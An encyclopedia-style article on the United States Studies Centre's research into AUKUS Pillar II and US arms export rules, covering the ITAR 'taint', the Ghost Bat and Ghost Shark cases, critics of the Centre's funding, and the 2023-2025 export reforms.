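# The United States Studies Centre on AUKUS Pillar II: Export Controls and Advanced Military Technology

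## The Centre, AUKUS Pillar II and the rules on defence exports

The United States Studies Centre (USSC) is a research and teaching centre at the University of Sydney that studies American politics, foreign policy and technology for an Australian audience. Since 2022 its researchers have also published a series of reports on AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. AUKUS has two parts: Pillar I, which gives Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II, which develops other advanced military technology, from artificial intelligence to hypersonic missiles. The Centre is best known in this field for arguing that US rules on arms exports deter the firms and allies whose technology Pillar II needs.

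### What Pillar II covers

Pillar II began with four technology areas: cyber, artificial intelligence and autonomy, quantum technologies, and undersea capabilities. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro 2024), a background report for the US Congress, explains that "undersea" here means underwater systems other than crewed submarines, such as drones. In April 2022 the three governments added hypersonics (very fast missiles, and defences against them), electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing, which made eight workstreams. The last two are meant to support the six technology workstreams by bringing commercial technology into defence faster and moving sensitive information between the three governments.

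Each workstream has its own working group, and Nicastro warns that the groups may operate quite differently from one another and that much of their work may be classified. He lists the kinds of cooperation open to them: exchanging controlled technical information, exchanging personnel, joint research and testing, joint production, and joint purchasing. Nearly all of these involve moving something across a border under government controls, so export rules matter a great deal to Pillar II.

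Pillar II has no common budget. In a 2023 explainer, the United States Studies Centre contrasted it with NATO, which has joint funds for such work, and tried to add up what each AUKUS country had set aside. Australia had committed A$151.6 million over four years but had not said how it would spend the money. The US Department of Defense had asked Congress for US$25 million for five projects, the largest being US$10 million for equipment that undersea drones would carry. Britain had announced no funding specific to Pillar II. These are small sums for six fields of military technology, though the governments may have been paying for related work under other budget headings.

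Pillar II was supposed to show results well before the submarines, which Australia does not expect until the 2030s. The governments promised experiments and demonstrations in four of the eight areas before 2025. They had held a first trial in Britain in April 2023, where teams retrained AI models while drones were flying and exchanged models between the three nations. In the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026), Sophie Mayo describes a quick deterrent effect as part of the original design. It is less clear who promised "quick wins". The Centre's explainer attributed that hope to Pillar II's "most ardent supporters", while Nicastro attributes the expectation of faster results to "some analysts and policymakers", citing as an example William Greenwalt, who later became the lead author of the Centre's best-known report. According to the Australian Department of Defence,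 the governments did not announce their first "signature project", on equipment for undersea drones, until 30 May 2026.

### How a part crosses the border

Suppose an Australian firm is building a small undersea drone. It wants a sonar unit from an American supplier and the drawing that shows how to install it.

The first question is which US rules apply. If the sonar is a military item, it falls under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). If it is a sensor that survey companies also buy, it more likely falls under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. A single drone can easily contain parts of both kinds, so its maker may have to deal with both departments. The Centre's researchers direct most of their criticism at the ITAR.

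If the sonar is military, someone has to apply for a licence, which is the US government's permission for a particular export to a particular recipient for a stated use. The American supplier usually files the application, and the Australian firm provides the details of who will use the sonar and for what. The application goes to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, and the Pentagon's technology security office may also advise on it. Officials can approve it, refuse it, or approve it with conditions.

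The ITAR covers technical data and services as well as hardware, so emailing a drawing of a sonar to Australia is an export and requires permission, just as shipping the sonar does.

Two years later the drone works, and New Zealand's navy wants ten. Sending the sonar units from Australia to a third country is a re-export, so the Australian firm must go back to the State Department for permission. It also needs permission to give the drawing to another Australian company that the original licence does not cover, even though the drawing never leaves Australia.

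Greenwalt and Tom Corben describe this second round of permission in *Breaking the barriers*, which the United States Studies Centre published in May 2023. They write that most other countries approve an export once and then trust the buyer's government to enforce the rules. Their example complicates this contrast, because Poland and other European states had to ask Germany before they could send Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine. So the United States is not alone in wanting a say over where its weapons end up, and Greenwalt and Corben don't dispute that it should have one over complete weapons and large components. They object that a single minor part, or US know-how used in the design, can bring a whole product under the re-export rule. They call this effect the ITAR "taint".

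This transaction is now simpler for many items. In August 2024 the three governments announced a "licence-free environment", as the Australian Department of Defence's *Generational export reforms to boost AUKUS trade and collaboration* (2024) called it. Approved companies can use the resulting AUKUS exemption instead of a licence, except for a list of sensitive technologies, which are still subject to the older procedure.

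### The researchers and how they work

The Centre publishes long reports, shorter policy briefs and explainers, holds roundtables and runs a podcast. A February 2026 episode, *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?*, illustrates how sceptical the questions have become, even at a centre that wants Pillar II to succeed.

The Centre's evidence on AUKUS comes largely from interviews. Greenwalt and Corben talked to subject specialists, companies and officials across the three countries. For *The UK R&D ecosystem's strategic capability towards AUKUS Pillar II* (2025), Sophia Gaston interviewed senior people in British universities, industry and research bodies, and kept them anonymous so that they could speak freely. Interviews seem like the right method for this subject, because a company that decides not to bid for a Pentagon contract for fear of losing control of its technology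 seldom says so publicly, and asking is about the only way to find out. But outsiders can't check an unnamed person's account. Companies that pay for export compliance also have an obvious interest in lighter rules, so their testimony is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

Greenwalt was a non-resident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, when he wrote for the Centre. He had earlier worked inside the US system he criticises, as the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for industrial policy. Corben was still a research fellow in the Centre's Foreign Policy and Defence Program in February 2026, according to the notes for the *USSC Briefing Room* podcast. The two also wrote the sequel, *AUKUS enablers?* (2024).

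Jennifer Jackett wrote the United States Studies Centre's 2022 report on AUKUS and Australia's technology base, and the Centre has since listed her as a non-resident fellow. Mayo was a research associate there and had become a non-resident fellow by February 2026. Gaston is a research fellow at the Centre for Statecraft and National Security at King's College London.

*Australia’s innovation, science and technology environment* (2026), a United States Studies Centre paper by Peter Dean, Esther Soulard and Adeline Williams, examines what universities could contribute to Pillar II. When it appeared, Soulard was a senior research associate at the Centre and Williams was a non-resident fellow. Dean directed the Foreign Policy and Defence Program from 2022 to 2025, and Lavina Lee succeeded him. He is now the Centre's senior adviser for defence strategy and, according to his profile there, a professor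 at the Australian National University. He also helped lead the secretariat of the Australian government's 2023 Defence Strategic Review, so he has worked on the policy he now assesses.

| Publication | Written by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Laying the foundations for AUKUS* | Jackett | 2022 |
| *Breaking the barriers* | Greenwalt and Corben | May 2023 |
| *AUKUS enablers?* | Greenwalt and Corben | August 2024 |
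| *The UK R&D ecosystem’s strategic capability towards AUKUS Pillar II* | Gaston | 20 November 2025 |
| *Impact and effort* | Mayo | 15 January 2026 |
| *Australia’s innovation, science and technology environment* | Dean, Soulard and Williams | 3 February 2026 |

### Who pays, and does it matter?

The United States Studies Centre was founded with Australian money. Prime Minister John Howard announced a A$25 million endowment in 2006, and the Centre opened the following year, according to its *Mission and history*. The American Australian Association, a private body, administered the endowment.

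The Centre's *Sources of funding* shows that its current supporters include the Australian government, the University of Sydney, the US State Department and three companies with large defence businesses: Lockheed Martin Australia, Northrop Grumman Australia and Thales Australia. Microsoft, the South Korean embassy and several Japanese bodies also support it. The Centre gets some of its other income from student fees and investments.

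The Centre also sets out its safeguards there. It claims sole editorial control, attributes the views in each publication to its authors alone, and says it turns down research "when a partner wants a predetermined conclusion". It also says it "does not engage in third-party advocacy", which is in tension with an entry on Australia's public register of foreign influence. The student newspaper Honi Soit reported that, under an arrangement signed with the State Department in late 2018, the Centre was to hold a conference and publish policy recommendations, and that the register listed this as "general political lobbying". That phrase is one of the register's standard categories and sounds more serious than holding a conference, but a foreign government was still paying for recommendations to Australian policymakers.

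Critics have gone much further. *The US Studies Centre* (2023), an essay in the Australian journal Pearls and Irritations, called the Centre "Washington's mole in plain sight" and accused it of never criticising American foreign policy, except when Washington tries to avoid a war or follows Donald Trump. The essay recalled that Michael Baume, a former deputy chairman of the American Australian Association, warned in 2006 that the association would withdraw its funding if anti-American prejudice took hold at the Centre. *Guardian defence story forgets to disclose weapons links* (2022), published by the news site Michael West Media, made the narrower complaint that Guardian Australia had reported on a Centre paper without telling readers about the Centre's funding from the State Department, Northrop Grumman or Thales. The complaint about disclosure is fair. But the paper, which warned of rising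 American isolationism and urged Australia to become more autonomous, is weak evidence that the Centre speaks for Washington.

The work on export controls is even harder to reconcile with that charge. The State Department helps to fund the Centre and also runs the ITAR, yet Greenwalt and Corben call the ITAR "inefficient, indiscriminate, and immaterial", trace its faults to an outdated "superpower mindset", and conclude that it has become a threat to US national security. Corben complained in the Centre's press release that the rules don't distinguish a close ally like Australia from "another power like Brazil or Latvia", though Latvia is a NATO ally of the United States. The Centre published Greenwalt's draft orders and laws as an annex, *Proposals for executive branch and congressional action to reform ITAR*, but noted that it took no institutional position on them.

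The literal accusation, that the Centre never criticises US policy, is wrong, but a weaker version is easier to defend. Greenwalt and Corben attack the ITAR because it slows the alliance down in its competition with China, and they take both the alliance and the competition for granted. The Centre's stated aims include strengthening Australia's relationship with the United States, and its export-control reports don't examine whether AUKUS is a good idea. The US government was also divided. Congress and the State Department disagreed over these rules in 2023, and the Centre's researchers were much closer to the Republicans who wanted a broad exemption than to the State Department, which provides some of the Centre's funding.

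Two of the later briefs, Gaston's and the one by Dean, Soulard and Williams, include a note that the State Department supported them. Both make recommendations to London and Canberra and propose few changes to US policy. This could reflect the funding or, equally, the subject, since both are about how Britain and Australia run their own research systems.

The Centre's funding from defence companies raises a more direct conflict of interest, because Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Thales work in the trade that the ITAR governs, and lighter licensing would save them effort. But looser rules would also expose these sponsors to more competition. Greenwalt and Corben report that large contractors often treat compliance as "the cost of doing business", while small firms that lack the lawyers and the cash stay out of the American market.

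## Why the Centre's researchers say US export rules block joint development

Greenwalt and Corben published *Breaking the barriers* in May 2023, before Congress had changed any of the rules they criticise. The United States Studies Centre report combines a history of earlier reforms, an analysis of American law and interviews in the three countries. They argue that the ITAR gives companies a sound reason to keep their best technology away from the Pentagon. Many people had already complained that US licences take too long, but Greenwalt and Corben argue that quicker licensing would not remove that reason.

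The Centre's researchers worry less about the submarines. Several people they interviewed said that the 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain on nuclear propulsion works better than the ITAR, although the technology it covers is far more secret. Pillar II has no such agreement, and it needs engineers from different countries to change one another's designs.

### How the eight faults fit together

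Greenwalt and Corben list eight overlapping "deadly sins" of the ITAR: an outdated mindset, the same controls for trivial and important items, control that extends abroad, no distinction between countries, slow transactional processing, the ITAR taint, a lack of reciprocity, and a demand for predictability.

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the law behind the ITAR, covers "defence articles", which can be objects, services or technical data. Greenwalt and Corben say the law never clearly defines these terms, so the State Department decides what they cover and interprets them broadly. Companies told them of a commercial valve and a painted bracket that needed the same handling as a missile's guidance system. Firms that fear fines and prosecution report themselves for trivial breaches, and the number of these reports then prompts calls for stricter controls.

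Greenwalt and Corben say little about a large reform that had already dealt with part of this problem. The Obama administration shortened the list of items the ITAR covers. According to Paul Esau's *The trojan submarine* (2024), the most detailed critique of the case against the ITAR, the change cut British licence requests by two-thirds and Australian requests by half. So the valve and the bracket are fair examples of how the rules can work, but there were probably fewer such cases in 2023 than in 2008.

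The rules also barely distinguish between recipients. Greenwalt and Corben write that Australia has much the same legal standing as Serbia, and that only Canada has a general exemption. The State Department replied that it processes Australian and British requests faster than anyone else's. Greenwalt and Corben answer that no law requires it to, and that every application still goes through the same steps, including requests that officials have approved many times before.

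Ashley Townshend of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made a similar point in Export Compliance Daily's *US 'Has to' Reform ITAR, Former DOD Official Says*. Townshend said agencies debate at length whether to release a technology to Australia when "the answer is nearly always yes". Officials gain nothing by hurrying, and a mistake can end their careers or lead to fines or even jail. When an American contractor trying to get material to Ukraine complained that a missing serial number was holding up the licence, an official replied, "I don't care about the urgency; I have a process to comply with."

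Before American engineers can advise a foreign firm, the partners usually need a technical assistance agreement, in which they tell the State Department which companies will do what, and when. This requirement suits research badly because people working on something new often don't know those details yet.

### The taint, step by step

Delay is only a cost, and a large contractor can budget for it. The taint is worse for a company because it can lose control of its own product. Greenwalt and Corben illustrate it with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing's Australian arm developed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their reasoning runs as follows:

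1. Boeing Australia designs the airframe without American input. The ITAR does not apply, and Australia can decide who may buy the aircraft.
2. The US Air Force obtains a Ghost Bat to help it develop drones of its own.
3. American engineers modify the aircraft. Under the ITAR their advice counts as a "defence service" and their drawings as technical data, however small the change.
4. Section 124.8(a)(5) of the ITAR now applies. It forbids anyone to pass a product made with that help to another foreign party without the State Department's approval.
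5. Later Ghost Bats include the change. Australia must ask Washington before it sells them to a third country, even though the underlying design is still Australian.

The Commerce Department's rules on dual-use goods have a *de minimis* threshold, so a small enough share of American content does not trigger US control over re-exports. Esau confirms that the ITAR has no such threshold. He disagrees with the Centre's researchers only about how much damage the law does, not about what it says.

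The last steps of the Ghost Bat case were still a forecast in 2023. The Pentagon had confirmed in 2022 that it had acquired at least one of the aircraft (Newdick 2026, *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales*). In 2023 Australia agreed with the US Air Force and Navy to work on it together, and controlled American equipment did enter the design, mostly for communications and weapons. But Glen Ferguson, who runs the programme at Boeing, told Aviation Week that the company had kept this equipment separate and could remove it for other customers (*Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops*). In March 2026 Boeing and the German company Rheinmetall agreed to offer the drone to Germany (Greene, *RAAF AI combat drone*), and in June they unveiled an enhanced version in Berlin (Jennings 2026, *ILA 2026*).

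The taint did not stop the collaboration, but Boeing had to design around it. Removing a radio is much easier than removing advice, because once an American engineer has helped to reshape a wing or rewrite the flight software, nobody can take that contribution out. Greenwalt and Corben worry most about this situation.

The researchers also cite a case from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when Britain and other allies gave the United States technology for defeating roadside bombs without conditions. After the Americans modified it, they could not send it back to the same allies without a State Department licence, although most of the intellectual property was foreign. The report gives this case less space than the Ghost Bat, but it is better evidence because the taint had already done harm.

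### Building without Americans

A company that expects this can keep American defence know-how out of its product from the start. Greenwalt and Corben say Australian firms were already doing so in drones, radar, quantum computing and space surveillance. Their main example is Ghost Shark, a very large uncrewed submarine from Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American company. Anduril brought a commercial vehicle to Australia, and engineers there did the military work. David Goodrich, Anduril Australia's chief executive, called the result "ITAR free" in Breaking Defense's *Upstart Anduril Australia hopes to make 100s of large drone subs* (2022).

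Greenwalt and Corben regard this as a wasteful workaround. US Navy engineers might have improved Ghost Shark, and the Navy needed a similar drone because it had just abandoned Snakehead, a large undersea drone, after 14 years and US$200 million. Instead, Australian engineers have to repeat work that Americans could have shared with them, and the allies may end up with equipment that doesn't work together. In April 2024, Ghost Shark was still not formally part of AUKUS, according to Defense One (2024), although Pillar II is partly meant to develop undersea drones.

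Anduril's reasons for building Ghost Shark this way are less clear. In Breaking Defense's *Anduril bets it can build 3 large autonomous subs for Aussies* (2022), Anduril's Christian Brose rejected the suggestion that the company was "avoiding" the ITAR. The company does hope to export, and Cowan's *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV* reports that Goodrich sees considerable potential abroad. The design did not keep Ghost Shark out of the United States, where one arrived in August 2024, according to ASDNews' *Ghost Shark XL-AUV Arrives in the United States* (2024).

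Silentium Defence, a small company in Adelaide, fits the argument less well. Greenwalt and Corben cite its radars, which track objects in orbit, as another ITAR-free technology. Five months after their report came out, Silentium announced its first American sale, of a portable radar, and set up a US company, according to Breaking Defense's *Small Aussie firm sets up in US with big plans* (2023). It was already supplying Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Silentium clearly wasn't avoiding the American market, though it may still have been guarding its technology, since selling a finished radar is less risky than letting American engineers redesign it.

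Besides Ghost Shark and Silentium, the report names ITAR-free projects at Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so three of its four named companies belong to American groups. Greenwalt and Corben suggest that Boeing and Lockheed had exports in mind. Restrictions on exports are a real drawback of the ITAR, but they differ from the fear the two describe elsewhere, that a small foreign inventor will lose control of its intellectual property to the State Department.

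Greenwalt and Corben rely mostly on unnamed interviewees for evidence that companies fear the ITAR. The interviewees said that some companies refuse to adapt products for American customers or withhold technology from the US military. The named cases show that some companies design products with the ITAR in mind, but neither the cases nor the interviews show how common this is. Greenwalt and Corben chose examples that fit their argument, without comparing them with companies that accepted the ITAR and prospered, or with companies that stayed away because of other barriers, such as American rules that reserve many smaller Pentagon contracts for domestic firms. A survey of why companies did or didn't bid would provide much better evidence.

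### Why earlier fixes disappointed

Greenwalt and Corben describe AUKUS as at least the third attempt to loosen these rules for Australia and Britain. The earlier attempts had to get around a 2000 law that stopped the president from exempting any country except Canada without a binding bilateral agreement. Congress had passed the law after trouble with Canada's exemption.

George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to give Britain and Australia the same treatment as Canada. Congress did not act, so the administration negotiated a defence trade treaty with each country and signed both in 2007. The British treaty took effect on 13 April 2012, according to the Federal Register (2013), and the Australian one a year later. Each was supposed to let an approved community of companies and agencies exchange many less sensitive items without licences.

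By then Congress had passed a law that fixed the details, so officials couldn't adjust the treaties when companies found them unattractive. As Esau points out, the treaties also covered only items that the governments themselves would use, which made them of little value to a company with other customers. One person told Greenwalt and Corben that the treaties were "completely useless", and lawyers advised clients to avoid them. Esau also reports that companies rarely use them, but adds that nobody has to publish figures on their use.

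The next attempt used the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of American and Canadian defence suppliers. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had Britain and Australia added through the 2017 defence act, hoping to create something like a free trade area for defence. But his committee had no authority over export controls, which are the responsibility of the foreign affairs committees and the State Department. Congressional staff said the department refused even to discuss export control reform in this forum. Brendan Thomas-Noone, then a researcher at the Centre, argued in *Change ITAR For Aussies & Brits* that the grouping needed changes to the ITAR to work properly. The grouping did bring some benefits, including better alignment of its members' rules on foreign investment.

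In 2022 the State Department began piloting open general licences, which replace individual applications with one standing permission for a whole class of transactions. Australian industry found them useful for some existing programmes, but they covered only the maintenance, repair and storage of unclassified equipment. They excluded anything on the missile technology list, which includes some drones and precision munitions. They also excluded work on new capabilities, so they could not help with joint development.

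Greenwalt and Corben mostly blame Congress and the State Department for this record. Esau places more of the blame on the British and Australian governments, which wanted relief from the ITAR but would not align their own controls with it. He relies partly on a private interview, so his account is no easier to check than theirs. Both explanations may be right, since Congress would probably have written looser terms for allies whose rules it trusted.

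### What Greenwalt and Corben would change

Greenwalt and Corben propose an executive order from President Biden, backed by legislation. An order would be quick and would give cover to officials who favoured reform, but the president could not grant a general exemption alone. A law would last longer but might take years. Their interviewees disagreed about which would work better. Greenwalt drafted text for both in the annex, on which the Centre takes no institutional position.

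One of the report's options for Congress is a "blanket exemption", but most of its proposals are more selective and depend on where a technology comes from. Breaking Defense's *Aussie thinktank calls for sweeping ITAR changes for AUKUS* summarised the report as a call for the blanket exemption.

- For existing American technology, the State Department would issue broad standing licences to a trusted group of companies. One early use would be to let Australian factories make American precision munitions.
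- For technology that is mainly Australian or British, the United States would stop attaching the ITAR to the allies' intellectual property. Many parts could go back to their original makers for repair without a licence.
- For technology that the allies develop together, each country would control the knowledge its own organisations produced, under its own laws. The report applies this to the six Pillar II technology areas, and Greenwalt's annex extends it to fourteen, including biotechnology, microelectronics and space.

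The Centre's researchers also want a *de minimis* threshold for American help, like the one for dual-use goods. Neither document gives a figure, though the threshold's effect would depend heavily on it. An American engineer's share of a design would also be much harder to measure than the American parts in a drone.

Greenwalt and Corben recognise that an exemption on the Canadian model would not immediately remove the taint, because the taint comes from a State Department regulation, not the law itself. Greenwalt therefore drafted a clause giving control of a product to the country that finally manufactures it, regardless of any American advice that went into it. His more drastic version would limit the ITAR to physical items when the recipient is Australia or Britain. This would end the taint, but it would also lift ITAR controls on unclassified technical data for nearly every American weapon,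 a very large concession to solve a problem with jointly designed drones.

### Is the dilemma real?

Esau, a researcher at the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control in Washington, thinks critics "manufactured" what he calls the "AUKUS-ITAR dilemma". He says companies and governments had wanted lighter rules since the 1990s, largely for commercial reasons, and used AUKUS to push for them again. He is probably right about the history, but companies with commercial motives can still be right about the rules.

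His figures are harder to answer. The Pentagon told Congress in 2023 that more than 90 per cent of US defence exports to Australia go through government-to-government sales, which need no ITAR licence. For the remaining trade, the State Department took just under 40 days on average to process a licence, and usually less for Australia and Britain. These figures weaken the complaint about delay, but they are much less relevant to joint development, because buying American helicopters is different from designing a drone together, and a company that decides not to work with Americans never appears in the licensing statistics.

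Esau's point about technology seems stronger. Most work on AI and quantum computing happens in commercial firms and, where US export controls apply, they are often the Commerce Department's rather than the ITAR. Relaxing the ITAR would therefore do little to speed up that research. It would matter more for hypersonics and electronic warfare, which are military from the start, and when a commercial AI system becomes part of a weapon. Even there, Esau expects changes to secrecy rules and procurement to help more. Greenwalt and Corben also criticise American secrecy rules, but they call ITAR reform "make-or-break" for every part of AUKUS, and their evidence doesn't support that for AI.

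Greenwalt and Corben's argument is also weak on the allies' own controls. Before the recent reforms, Australian law did not stop a company from handing controlled technology to a foreign national inside Australia, and Britain had a similar gap. Neither country checked what happened to its exports as the United States does. Some of their interviewees nonetheless dismissed doubts about allied security as a "red herring", though Greenwalt and Corben briefly acknowledge that both allies would have to change their own rules. Congress made such changes a condition in December 2023, when it required comparable controls, and Esau, writing in 2024, thinks it was right to. Both accounts cite the FBI's 2,000 or so investigations linked to China. Greenwalt and Corben use the figure to show that American industry leaks too, while Esau uses it to explain why controls should stay tight.

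Esau's last comparison is with Canada, which has had an exemption for decades without becoming a partner in advanced research. About 86 per cent of its defence transactions with the United States involve products rather than services or research. He concludes that an exemption like Canada's would not deliver Pillar II. But he also notes that Canadians still need technical assistance agreements to receive technical data, so their exemption leaves most of the taint in place. Greenwalt and Corben wanted to remove that part of the ITAR most, and we can't infer from Canada's experience what would happen if Congress did so.

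## The export reforms since 2023 and the Centre's part in them

Soon after *Breaking the barriers* came out in May 2023, Republicans in Congress introduced three bills to loosen the ITAR for Australia and Britain. The KOALA Act and the BRITS Act in the House of Representatives would have given the two countries a nearly unconditional exemption, much like Canada's. The sponsors of the TORPEDO Act in the Senate also argued that both allies already controlled their exports well enough. Congress instead chose a narrower plan that the State Department and leading Democrats favoured. It made the exemption depend on how closely the allies' controls matched American ones.

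### The dispute over comparability

Both sides accepted that Australian and British controls should be "comparable" to American ones, but disagreed about what that meant. The Republicans thought it was enough that the allied systems worked. They pointed out that Washington already trusted both countries with some of its most sensitive intelligence. Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, added that China had stolen military technology from the United States itself, and that he knew of no publicly reported case of such theft in Australia or Britain.

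The State Department wanted the allies' rules to resemble its own. It was particularly worried about "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national without sending anything abroad. An Australian engineer could, for example, give a foreign colleague in Adelaide the login details for a server, and the colleague could keep using them after leaving the country.

Democrats also feared leaks to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited a warning from Australia's security chief that industrial espionage had increased since the AUKUS announcement. Others raised the case of a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots, and said Australia seemed to have no legal way to extradite him.

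Greenwalt and Corben reply that these critics seldom gave examples of major breaches in either country. But both allies' controls had gaps at the time, so the small number of known breaches isn't very reassuring. An independent review of Australia's controls in December 2023 found no apparent serious, deliberate breaches, but expected AUKUS to make any weaknesses more tempting to exploit.

That month Congress settled the matter in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024. The president could exempt each ally only after certifying that its export controls were comparable to American ones and that it had given the United States a similar exemption. The tests included US approval before re-exports, binding promises from end users, a watchlist of suspect buyers, and controls on giving unclassified information to foreigners. The act did not say how closely an ally's rules had to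 follow the American text. Kevin Wolf, an American expert on trade controls, argued that the two countries' rules did not need to be the same, but the State Department effectively made the decision and interpreted "comparable" strictly. Greenwalt and Corben concede that the supporters of a strict standard won.

### What the three governments changed

Two Australian acts became law in April 2024. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act created three offences, which apply when someone acts without a permit:

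- giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia
- passing on military or sensitive dual-use items that someone had earlier exported from Australia
- providing services related to military goods to foreign nationals abroad

Australia exempted much trade with Britain and the United States from its export controls. The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act dealt with the training of foreign nationals, the problem the pilot's case had raised. Britain created an open general licence for AUKUS trade.

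The US Commerce Department moved faster than the State Department. In April 2024 it dropped licence requirements, with immediate effect, for about 80 per cent of the military, missile-related and jet-engine items it controls that go to Australia and Britain. It expected this to remove the need for 1,800 licences worth more than US$7.5 billion a year. The change should help with AI and quantum technology, where Commerce's EAR often matters more than State's ITAR. It helps less once a commercial product is turned into a weapon, because the ITAR still applies if American engineers do the military work. Companies therefore still have a reason to do that work in Australia, as Anduril did with Ghost Shark.

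The same month, the State Department reported to Congress on the allies' progress but did not certify them, according to Harris (2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). Commerce had just described both allies' controls as comparable, and Greenwalt and Corben treat the contrast as a sign of the State Department's rigidity. But Commerce also cited the allies' recent reforms, so it was not endorsing the old Australian law.

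The US State Department (2024) published a draft exemption on 1 May. It certified Australia and the United Kingdom on 15 August, and the AUKUS exemption took effect on 1 September. Authorised users can now send one another many military items, drawings and services without a licence, provided these stay within the three countries. Items on the Excluded Technologies List (ETL) still need a licence, although the law requires officials to decide within 30 days for exports under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others. The American law firm Holland & Knight (2025) pointed out that the exemption also covers trade unrelated to AUKUS.

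### The 70 per cent and the 30 per cent

Greenwalt and Corben wrote *AUKUS enablers?* before the certification and added a note about it as the report went to press. The report therefore assesses the draft exemption, and its figures are forecasts.

The main figures on the reforms come from the Australian government. It expected licence-free treatment for over 70 per cent of American exports to Australia under the ITAR and over 80 per cent of defence trade under the EAR. It also expected to stop requiring about 900 Australian permits a year, worth A$5 billion, for exports to Britain and the United States. Elsewhere in the report, Greenwalt and Corben describe the 70 and 80 per cent as shares of all Australia–US defence trade, by volume and by value. The government's figures are safer to quote because each is tied to a specific set of rules.

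Greenwalt and Corben estimate that the ETL would exclude the remaining trade, about 30 per cent. They attribute most of this to international arms control commitments, and 5 to 10 percentage points to decisions by the three governments. They welcome the change for spare parts, repairs and existing weapons. But they call the result "AUKUS by country, but not by technology", because they think the list includes most of the technology Pillar II is about.

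Greenwalt and Corben give the example of a jointly developed system in which 90 per cent of the components qualify for the exemption. If the system were a drone and the other 10 per cent were a guidance unit on the ETL, engineers in the three countries could exchange drawings of the wings freely but would need a licence to work together on the guidance unit. Greenwalt and Corben argue that the guidance unit would also bring the whole aircraft back under the ordinary rules when the partners tried to move or sell it.

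The final rule, in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), appeared on 30 December 2025 and supports only part of this. The department said that a product does not become excluded just because it has anti-tamper technology already installed, but it did not extend this principle to the rest of the ETL.

The 90/10 example understates the problem for sales to other countries. The old taint came from a clause in technical assistance agreements, which companies using the exemption no longer need, so one commenter asked whether the taint had gone too. The State Department replied that it had not, because authorised users must accept terms that keep products made with American data or services under US re-export control. An Australian firm that builds an undersea drone with American help must still get US approval before selling it to New Zealand, even if nothing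 in the drone is on the ETL. Authorised users within the three countries can transfer the same drone to one another without a licence, which is a real improvement for joint work.

The State Department also defended its control over advice. In one hypothetical case, Australia's defence department hires an American company to advise on a classified electronic system and supplies all the information itself. The State Department said the company would still need approval to provide this classified service, because the United States wants a say in how its experts' knowledge is used even when no American data changes hands. Greenwalt and Corben had asked it to give up this power over technology that is mainly Australian or British.

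Greenwalt was more pessimistic than the report. According to the United States Studies Centre, he said Pillar II "will be impossible to execute" under the reforms, except for specialised military technology from specialised contractors. That is too strong, because his own report describes a shared AI algorithm for processing surveillance data that the three countries had developed and were close to using before the exemption existed.

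### Missiles and large drones

Many of the ETL's exclusions come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members agree to limit transfers of missiles, large drones and related technology. The regime puts the most sensitive items in Category I and applies looser limits to those in Category II. According to Greenwalt and Corben, all three AUKUS countries apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests to export MTCR technology.

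This is awkward for a partnership meant to develop hypersonic missiles and advanced drones. The United States has agreed to sell Australia Tomahawk cruise missiles despite the presumption. But a sale needs approval for a known product, while joint developers have to exchange unfinished designs and test results for years.

The MTCR is voluntary, so governments have some freedom to interpret it. In 2020 the Trump administration began treating drones with a top speed of no more than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which made them easier to export. Greenwalt and Corben want the AUKUS countries to adopt a "strong presumption of sharing" for selected Pillar II technologies, mainly from Category II. In June 2024 two House Republicans went further, proposing a bill to end the presumption of denial for NATO and Five Eyes allies. Democrats objected, partly because they wanted the United States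 to make any change jointly with Australia and Britain.

A stronger objection is that the MTCR is one of the few remaining missile arrangements that include both Russia and the United States, and if Washington makes exceptions for its friends, Moscow can do the same. Greenwalt and Corben acknowledge the risk to non-proliferation. Their focus on Category II would limit that risk, but it would also leave out much of the technology for hypersonic weapons, a field in which they say the allies are losing ground or already behind.

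The State Department has made a smaller change, removing from the ETL some missile-related entries that covered neither Category I items nor Category II items for rockets. In the final rule, it rejected two commenters' request to limit the remaining missile entry to complete drones. It did not want companies to interpret the MTCR for themselves, since an error in a licence application is less dangerous than an error by a company that exports without a licence.

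### Who gets in, and who can be shut out

Australian and British companies have to enrol as authorised users, accept the American terms and pass a government review, while American companies only have to be registered with the State Department and eligible for export licences. Greenwalt and Corben objected to this imbalance in the draft rule. They expected the State Department to make the final decision on allied companies, while Canberra and London had no veto over American ones, and they proposed a joint vetting body. The final rule no longer requires the allies' national government departments to appear on the list of users, but American companies still don't need Australian or British approval.

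The United States can also suspend the exemption. In April 1999 the State Department withdrew Canada's, which dated from 1941, after investigations into at least three diversions of missile-related technology to China. Canada got part of it back in 2001, after bringing its controls closer to the American ones. The 2023 act lets the president suspend the AUKUS exemption after "a substantial change in circumstance", which could include a serious leak. Greenwalt and Corben think a suspension is unlikely, given how much the three governments have invested in AUKUS, and some Canadians told them that Australia had already gone further than Canada had to. But comparable laws would not necessarily protect Australia from the political reaction to a scandal.

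Australia may also have created a taint of its own. Its new resupply offence can apply to sensitive goods and technology after they leave the country, so foreign companies might hesitate to use them. If an American weapons system not covered by the exemptions used Australian know-how, Canberra might gain a say over where that system went. Greenwalt and Corben say Washington did not seem to have realised this.

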